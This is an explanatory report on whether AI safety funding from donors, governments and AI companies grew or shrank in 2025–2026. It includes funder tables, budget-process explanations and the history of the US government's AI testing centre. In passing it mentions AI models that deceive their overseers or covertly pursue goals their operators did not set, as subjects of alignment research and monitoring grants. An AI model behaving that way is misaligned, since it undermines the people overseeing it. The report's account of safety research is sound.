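# AI safety funding and government safety programmes compared with total AI spending

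## What would it mean for AI safety funding to decline?

AI safety funding pays for research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including accidents, criminal misuse and the loss of human control over very capable systems. It comes from private donors, governments and AI companies. During 2025, many commentators claimed that this funding was lagging behind spending on AI itself, or even shrinking, and that governments were losing interest in AI safety.

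Whether they were right depends partly on what "decline" means. A safety budget can grow every year and still shrink as a share of the AI industry's spending. An office can also lose its best people without any cut to its budget.

### What the money buys

Much AI safety funding pays for alignment research. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. An alignment researcher might study why a model deceives its overseers, or design a training method that makes such deception rarer.

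Testing is a separate field, in which specialists try to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a company's network. Pre-deployment testing is done before the developer releases the model. The two government bodies that matter most here are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small unit of the US Commerce Department, referred to here as "the US centre". The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 to October 2026.

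Policy funding supports people who draft laws, technical standards and proposals for international agreements. Training funding helps newcomers enter the field. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a teaching organisation, now gives up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

There is no agreed definition of AI safety funding, so totals depend on which activities are counted. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, made $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits in 2025, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Manifund lists the Foundation's AI safety giving that year as zero, which is consistent because the $40.5 million came from a programme for community organisations. The Foundation's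 newer "AI resilience" programme is harder to classify because it combines model safety with protection for young users and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. The expert survey *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similarly broad list of resilience funding, which includes $50 million from OpenAI for causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity. A strict count of safety research would exclude most of this funding.

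Safety researchers also need computing power, which a budget in dollars can miss. A company could raise its safety salaries while cutting its safety team's access to chips, and its accounts would show growth in safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats the safety effort as a share of a developer's computing power, and compares taking more compute for safety from customer services with taking it from research that makes models more capable. Which source is better depends partly on how much safety progress needs dedicated compute. If much of that progress happens without it, slowing capability research gives safety work more time, and extra chips for safety teams add relatively little.

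### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest AI safety donor. It gives away mainly the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Governments run their own testing bodies and make research grants. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ their own safety researchers. They also give some money to outside safety organisations, which study or test AI systems without belonging to a company that builds them.

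*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the usual economic reason for others to fund research that AI developers need anyway. Basic research has high fixed costs, and its results also benefit others, including competitors. A company that pays for a discovery therefore captures only part of the benefit, so it spends less than the discovery is worth to society. Economists justify public research grants with the same reasoning. The paper limits this argument to basic research, which excludes much safety work because it makes marginal improvements to established techniques. It suggests that exploratory work, such as attempts to rethink how engineers build powerful systems, may be undersupplied. If so, funders are poor substitutes for each other, and a company that spends more on improving its own product does not make up for a university group's lost grant.

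This report compares safety funding with total spending on AI. The most visible part of that total is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips.

### Three meanings of decline

An absolute decline means fewer dollars or pounds than before. A decline after inflation means the money buys less than before, even if the cash sum has stayed the same or risen a little. A relative decline means a smaller share of total AI spending, whatever has happened to the sum.

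An invented example separates the first meaning from the last. Suppose that safety money rises from $10 million to $12 million in a year while AI spending rises from $100 billion to $200 billion. The sum has grown by 20%. The share has gone from 0.010% to 0.006%, which is a fall of 40%. The general rule is

new share ÷ old share = (1 + growth of safety money) ÷ (1 + growth of AI spending)

and here it gives 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6. When AI spending doubles, safety money must double too just to keep its share. This is a demanding standard in a boom. Investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a donor who raised a safety budget by 90% that year still lost ground against it.

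Safety's share of AI spending can also rise while safety funding falls. If safety funding fell from $10 million to $8 million while a crash halved AI spending to $50 billion, the share would rise from 0.01% to 0.016%. A falling share is bad news only if the need for safety work grows along with AI spending, and people disagree about whether it does.

The US centre's funding has declined after inflation, although the cash amount has stayed the same. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. If prices rose by 3% a year (a rate chosen for illustration), the third $10 million would buy what about $9.4 million bought in the first year. General inflation probably understates the loss, because a testing body spends most of its money on AI specialists.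 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told the House hearing covered in the article that such people could easily earn more in the private sector.

### Promised, permitted and paid

Headlines about funding report sums at different stages. The simplest distinction is between commitments, which is money promised, and disbursements, which is money paid out.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without a time frame. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) recorded. It had granted $7.6 million in 2024, the latest year with a tax filing. By late September 2026, according to press reporting that Manifund relays, it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and disbursed nearly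 $200 million. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, not cash paid out. Adding up all the sums from October 2025 onwards would give almost $28 billion, but would probably count some of the same dollars five times. Much of the money is also for medicine rather than AI safety.

American public money passes through more stages, and the names matter because the early ones sound like spending. The Constitution forbids spending except through "Appropriations made by Law", a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* takes as its starting point. The CBO, Congress's own budget office, explains the steps:

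- An authorisation sets up or continues a programme and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. Unless the act draws directly on the Treasury, which is the exception, the programme still has no money.
- An appropriation makes money available to an agency, usually for one fiscal year.
- An obligation is a legally binding commitment by the agency, such as a signed contract.
- An outlay is the payment itself, and corresponds to disbursement.

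A programme may spend less than Congress appropriated for it. Funds lapse if the agency doesn't legally commit them in time, and Congress can cancel unused funds through a rescission. If Congress hasn't passed a regular appropriation by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, it can pass a stopgap law that typically continues the previous year's amount, so a flat budget doesn't necessarily mean that Congress judged that amount to be right for the programme.

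In the summer of 2026, the US centre had an appropriation of $10 million. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount but then withdrew it. Adding the $20 million to the $10 million would combine spending that Congress had not yet authorised with money that the centre had.

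Comparing multi-year totals with annual budgets can also mislead. UK AISI got £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The larger figure evidently covers several years, so only the £66 million should be compared with the American $10 million. Using the £240 million would overstate the gap more than threefold. Industry figures need the same care, since the $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project is spread over four years. Governments also re-announce existing funding. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed new money for AI security in Britain's autumn 2026 Budget but noted that the money for quantum technology was existing funding in a new package.

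Researchers can also count the same money twice, because donors and recipients both report it. The research group FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), from supporters that include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those donors list the same grants in their own totals, so a researcher can add up what donors gave or what organisations received, but not both. UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, combines public and private money. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of it, and Microsoft, several governments and some charitable funders have also contributed. Counting the whole fund as British government spending would be wrong, as would counting OpenAI's contribution again under company spending.

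### Money and momentum

A programme can lose momentum even if its funding holds steady. Its specialists may leave for better pay, and the budget then goes to contractors or to replacements who need a year to learn the job. Its director may leave, which delays decisions. It may also lose authority. A testing body with no legal right to see unreleased models depends on the goodwill of companies and the support of its own ministers. If either weakens, its staff have less to test, but the programme costs the same. Its superiors may also stop it from publishing, so the public learns nothing from the tests it still runs. In February 2025 the US administration scrapped plans to send staff of its AI safety institute to an international summit in Paris, a change that would not appear in a budget table.

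AI safety work at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, may have slowed even as its funding grows. Manifund expects the foundation's AI safety giving to double from $10 million in 2025 to $20 million in 2026. But the head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by 1 November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor. It also had not announced any winners from its three calls for proposals that year, although it had promised decisions on two of them for the summer. This is weak evidence of a stall, since foundations are often slow to publish, but giving totals alone would not show one.

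More money can also arrive faster than a field can use it. Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money that a field can spend well, given its people, organisations and ideas. Kratsios's complaint about recruitment describes one limit, and grant-makers have their own. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started, recommended more than twice the upper end of its own estimate. Three weeks before it published those recommendations, the head of the company that runs the fund's process conceded that the round had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications that an evaluator had recommended had not gone through.

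### From Bletchley to the turn of 2025

Public funding for AI safety is recent. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and that November it hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States both launched AI safety institutes. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. Priorities shifted in early 2025. At the Paris summit in February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, put growth ahead of safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Days later the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the change as a way to build public confidence and drive adoption, while the minister, Peter Kyle, insisted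 that the institute's work "won't change". His statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) began with prosperity and wealth creation and then turned to risk. In June the American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name, as announced in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the institute, described its new role as industry's main point of contact in government. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, read the new name as a pivot from long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competition. Even so, Britain announced a further £120 million for its institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

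### The claim

*State of AI Report 2025*, by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, reviews a year of AI research, industry, politics and safety (Benaich, 2025). In the essay launching the report, Benaich called safety budgets "anemic" and compared the $133 million that 11 US safety organisations would spend that year with what frontier developers "burn in a day" (Air Street Press, 2025). He also wrote that the network of safety institutes had collapsed.

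The general claim is that money and political support for AI safety fell behind spending on AI in 2025, or fell outright. Benaich's comparison with a day's spending is about relative size at one moment, while his remark about the network is about momentum. Testing the general claim requires figures for more than one year from each kind of funder, and some record of what the people in these programmes could still do.

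## Has charitable funding for AI safety grown or shrunk?

Donors gave several times as much to AI safety in 2025 as in 2023, and even more in 2026. The size of the 2026 increase is uncertain because the biggest donors announce plans long before they publish grants. A few funds shrank or closed during the same years, including a long-standing source of small grants to individuals.

### From the FTX collapse to 2024

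Charitable funding for AI safety was very small until recently. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, were spending about $40 million a year on AI safety.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had given AI safety projects about $32 million, including $5 million to the research group Ought and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund shut down. Many organisations that had received grants after 11 August had to give the money back.

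The field lost a large donor in the Future Fund. In 2023, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mainly made small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4 million. In about half a year, the Future Fund had given 40% as much as these three donors gave in all of 2023.

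AI companies supplied some of the new money. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, and in December OpenAI announced another $10 million in research grants.

Comparisons between single years in this period are unreliable. A multi-year grant usually counts towards the year it was awarded, so one large grant can distort that year's total. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley for five years of work. Donors also fund each other. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' grants together counts some dollars twice.

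### What thirteen funders gave and planned

Manifund, which runs a platform for small grants, publishes a summary of 13 funders and last updated it on 1 November 2026. Some figures come from the funders, and others are guesses based on public information. They add up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
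|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no published list of safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Over $60m by August, the rest planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
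| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Published totals, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Published totals, extended to a full year |
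| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare. Astralis pools money from over a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, set up the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to pay for urgent work. Lightcone Commons started in July 2026. The GTR fund followed in September, when the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.

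### How much of the growth is real?

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so its figure matters most. The $1 billion is its allocation for catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI. The $409 million for 2025 is narrower, because Manifund added up the published grants of two funds, $324 million from an AI fund and $85 million from a general catastrophic risk fund. Some of the apparent increase therefore comes from the wider category.

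By mid-October 2026, Coefficient's public database listed $287 million of grants from those two funds for the year, less than in 2025, but it omitted some very large grants. They include $160 million for the research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these three brings the total to about $527 million, 29% more than the database shows for 2025, though that year's figure is probably incomplete too. Coefficient later put its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building alone at $351 million, more than the database shows for the entire AI fund that year.

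The rise at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is better documented. Its annual total rose from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025. In 2026 its main round recommended $63 million across 115 grants. SFF has revised that sum down by about $1.4 million since the first announcement, and it has not yet published the results of three smaller rounds.

These two funders are enough to rule out an absolute decline. Coefficient's $527 million and SFF's $63 million add up to $590 million, more than all 13 funders gave in 2025 on Manifund's figures. Coefficient's total may include $29 million of the SFF round that came from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor. Without that money the sum is $561 million, roughly level with 2025, even though two months of the year remain and the other eleven funders are not included.

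The case for a tripling is much weaker, because several of the other 2026 figures have little behind them:

- Longview's target of $200 million has disappeared from its website, which now gives no target. A running total on the site did rise from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, which would put $200 million within easy reach unless Longview changed what it counts.
- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and that includes its work outside AI.
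- Lightcone Commons expects its first round to grant about $45 million, but by 1 November it had published no results. The only public trace of a decision was a statement by Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, that it would receive $275,000.
- The Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised "more than $30 million" since 2023 by its own account, so it would need a lot of new money to give away $40 million in one year.

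These figures can be rough, as the last case shows. In Trace, a separate grants database, Manifund puts the same fund's 2026 giving at $25 million instead of $40 million. Most of Trace's entry for the fund is a lump-sum guess, and only 9% of its giving is broken down by grant. Trace covers about $3.5 billion of grants over two decades. Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels, which may be inaccurate, and that totals for funders that don't report are its own best guesses.

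Overlap between funders matters less than plans and definitions. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, so BlueDot's $11 million in grants may be partly Coefficient's money. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave nearly $3 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and about $2 million of the Lightcone round comes from the LTFF. Even if all of this money and Moskovitz's gifts to SFF and Lightcone were counted twice, the overlap would be about $50 million, or less than 3% of the 2026 total.

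The 2025 total is also slightly too low, and a higher starting point would make the growth look smaller. Manifund gives no figure for Astralis that year, although Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some donors are missing from the table, such as the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research nonprofit that lists $7 million of grants for 2025.

As a crude stress test, leaving out the OpenAI Foundation and halving every other 2026 figure except SFF's gives a total of $833 million, still 47% more than in 2025. Growth of about half is therefore a reasonable guess on pessimistic assumptions. For funding to triple, nearly every donor would have to carry out its plans, and all the money would have to count as AI safety funding.

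### The OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants

The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger donor than any of the others. At the end of 2025, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made the foundation the largest American charity by estimated assets. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

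It is unclear how much of the OpenAI Foundation's giving will go to AI safety. In June 2026 the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Only three members of its resilience team were publicly named, and the foundation described the team in August as "still small".

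The grants that the OpenAI Foundation has announced in detail are mostly for causes other than AI safety. In April it announced its first $100 million for life sciences. In October it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits for community services, arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). That month it also announced a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) to improve city services. These programmes may help people adapt to AI, but they don't fund model testing or alignment research.

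The foundation has been making grants faster since September. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). This is about 0.6% of the value of its stake, and it covers every programme. Manifund's figure of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is possible given these numbers, but nothing published yet confirms it.

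### What shrank

The clearest decline was at the Long-Term Future Fund. It gave about $5–6 million a year until 2024, usually across 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million, a fall of roughly 80%. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026.

The LTFF had around $3.7 million left when it closed, so lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Its outgoing managers partly blamed internal friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. About $2.8 million is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had not published any grants by 1 November. For independent researchers who needed a few months' pay in 2025, the closure had much the same effect as a funding cut.

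Other small grants have grown by more than enough to make up for the lost money. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. They totalled $9.15 million, more than the LTFF gave in a typical year, but they fund somewhat different things. Most are "rapid grants" that average about $3,000, and another 95 help people switch careers and average about $59,000. The LTFF's typical AI safety grant was about $25,000, often for research by someone already working independently. Small grants are also competitive. In a $1 million round in July 2026, the new platform grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications.

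Small funders often pay for an organisation's first months, so losing them can matter out of proportion to the sums they give. In August 2023, several grant-makers on Manifund gave a total of $143,000 to launch a research group called Timaeus. It later merged with Resolution, which then received Coefficient's $160 million. One success can't show that small grants are a good investment on average, but Coefficient could hardly have made such a large grant to a group that had never started.

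The AI companies' joint fund has shrunk too. It is managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Foundations and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, also contributed. In its latest round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for instance, received money to build monitors that detect when AI agents covertly pursue goals their operators didn't give them. The fund announced these grants in December 2025 and no others in the first ten months of 2026. It plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects", which Manifund takes as a sign that it is winding down, though the forum has not announced a closure.

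The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan is no longer on its website and apparently was never carried out. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowships while it reviews the programme. Older foundations remain minor donors in this field. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for a series of meetings on AI risk between leading scientists, a drop too small to affect the totals much.

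### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation is becoming another very large donor. Together, the two would provide about two thirds of the money.

There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Tallinn supplied $34 million of SFF's 2026 round and Moskovitz supplied $29 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, with tentative contributions of $10 million and about $5 million to its first round. A research group with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone has three funders, but most of its money could come from two people.

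Recipients are still better off with several funders than with one. FAR.AI plans to use the commitments it secured in 2025 to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* argues that diverse funding protects the organisation's independence and helps it survive changes in the funding climate. Different funders make separate decisions, so a rejection by one need not end a project. Having several funders offers less protection if they depend on the same donor and he loses his fortune or interest, as the FTX grantees discovered in 2022. The OpenAI Foundation brings a similar risk, because nearly all its wealth is in one company, whose value could fall sharply if investors lose confidence in AI.

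Concentrated funding also gives donors influence over what people in the field say and study. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant after objecting to the recipient's public statements. The company that runs SFF's grant process has said it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, and it also rules out funding calls for violence. When a handful of donors supply most of the money, a researcher whom they find too provocative has few other places to apply, even though donors are entitled to set such standards and the rule against calls for violence is easy to defend.

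Because the field is small, conflicts of interest are hard to avoid among advisers as well. In 2026 the same company invited nine outside organisations to advise on 30 to 35 disputed grants. One of the nine, FAR.AI, also receives money from SFF. The panel's advice is not binding, and the company has corrected earlier statements that implied the panel could veto grants.

### Money from AI companies

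A donor who owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest. Safety research can lead to regulation or delays that lower the company's value, so the donor has a financial reason to prefer uncontroversial work and to avoid funding critics. Many of the main donors have held such stakes. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also invested.

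Their grants don't necessarily serve their investments. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which would restrict the companies. A donor can therefore act against a financial interest, but one example isn't enough to tell how often others do.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it controls OpenAI and holds almost all its wealth in OpenAI shares. If a group it funds finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's models, the foundation could lose money. The foundation announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026, which gives the board a safety expert. But it has no public application process for AI safety grants and has not named its resilience grantees, so outsiders can't check whether it supports people who criticise the company.

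An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first managed the AI companies' joint fund, which kept some separation between the companies and the grants. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over. The Forum now manages grants for research that may reflect badly on its members.

Coefficient has adopted a stronger safeguard. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and it expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) donate their shares in those companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Coefficient can then fund work on AI policy without gaining or losing money when a law affects one of these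 companies. The rule allows exceptions, and it doesn't cover their donors' other holdings.

Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties that are active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding. Astralis will probably have to turn down more money in future, because some grant-makers expect billions of dollars in new safety funding, partly from employees of AI companies.

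## What happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

The US centre's regular budget has stayed at about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and its senior staff came under closer White House supervision. As of late November, Congress was considering more money for the centre but had not approved any.

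### A voluntary system

The Biden administration created the centre within NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. They did this voluntarily, and no law required them to continue.

The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to put the centre into law, said in early 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions" under Presidents Biden and Trump, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI.

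The centre manages voluntary agreements under which frontier developers let its staff assess their models and give feedback. It tests foreign models too, and in autumn 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. In theory, it also coordinates other federal agencies' work on AI risks.

Developers can refuse to take part, and they can ignore what the centre finds. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 invites them to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The centre doesn't lead this scheme. The order gave the job of designing classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame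 and Lennett, 2026).

The government can still block a model by other means. Also in June 2026, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, formally imposed the controls and lifted them at the end of the month, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the real decision as a contest between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. The centre appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic withdrew it, but its results seem to have had little influence, and the officials who can stop a release don't have to take them into account.

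Transformer, an AI policy publication, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Its article argues for a stronger centre and relies partly on anonymous sources. These are reasons to be cautious about its judgement that the administration has "sidelined" the centre. Its budget figures call for less caution because other outlets largely confirm them.

### Ten million dollars a year

For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre. The official statement accompanying the spending law sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The centre's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have spent less on it without breaking Congress's instructions. It apparently didn't, since *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials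 (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the centre's starting point for the next budget at $11 million.

The centre has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings its resources in 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times, probably because only Transformer counts the loan.

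A loan is a poor substitute for an appropriation because it usually has to be repaid. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems. Since May 2025 the fund has given priority to full repayment, though it can accept less for urgent projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If the centre has to repay the whole loan, it will owe as much as Congress gives it in a year. Its resources would fall by a third when the loan runs out unless Congress raised its appropriation.

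The Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Gates and Szakal say the planned uses include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing advanced Chinese models. They also list faster innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so a strict count of AI safety funding would leave out part of the increase.

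The figures in circulation refer to different stages of the budget process:

| Amount | Period | Stage | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m a year | Fiscal 2024–2026 | Appropriation | Congress provided it |
| $10m in total | Two years | Loan | Adds about $5m a year |
| $28m | Fiscal 2027 | President's request | Congress had not passed a full-year budget |
| $20m a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | Through committee, awaiting a House vote |
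| $100m a year | Fiscal 2027–2029 | Authorisation in a draft bill | Sponsors split the draft into smaller bills |

The administration has been much less generous to the rest of NIST. The same 2027 request would cut funding for the agency's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million. A year earlier the administration had proposed cutting NIST by $325 million, more than a quarter of its budget, but a House panel voted for an increase, according to MeriTalk. In the final law, Congress largely ignored the cuts the administration wanted at science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. NIST's laboratory funding fell by less than 2% between fiscal 2025 and 2026.

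### The bills in Congress

The executive branch set up the centre. Congress has funded it but never formally authorised it, so a future administration could close it or change its job without a vote in Congress. Supporters in both parties want to establish it in law.

Their main bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would authorise $20 million a year for six years and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient", but he withdrew his amendment for $100 million after conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The higher figure is therefore a well-informed supporter's rough estimate. It would make the centre's budget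 somewhat larger than that of its British counterpart.

According to Transformer, a House budget rule was also an obstacle, because it stops a new bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million in this case. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone could formally introduce them, but the House Science Committee lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. The figure in the bill stayed at $20 million. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill" by adding it too early.

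As a result, the bill would authorise less than the $28 million the White House has requested. The authorised amount would be double the centre's regular appropriation, but only a third more than the centre has in 2026 with the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do something similar to its current work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

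The committee widened the centre's duties to include research on explainability and interpretability, which are attempts to understand how AI models reach their outputs. It also told the centre to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on loan repayment.

Legal status would protect the centre from a hostile administration, but it wouldn't oblige companies to act on test results. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, came closer to imposing that duty. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published it in June 2026, and it would give the centre $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Large developers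 would have to hire a licensed auditor but could reject the auditor's advice. The draft lost support among Democrats because it would also override many state laws on AI development for three years.

The sponsors then divided the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a House vote in December. In February 2026, four senators, two from each party, introduced a separate bill to put the centre into law. A Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024, according to MeriTalk. The long wait suggests that agreement about the centre isn't enough to pass a bill, especially when sponsors attach it to more divisive measures.

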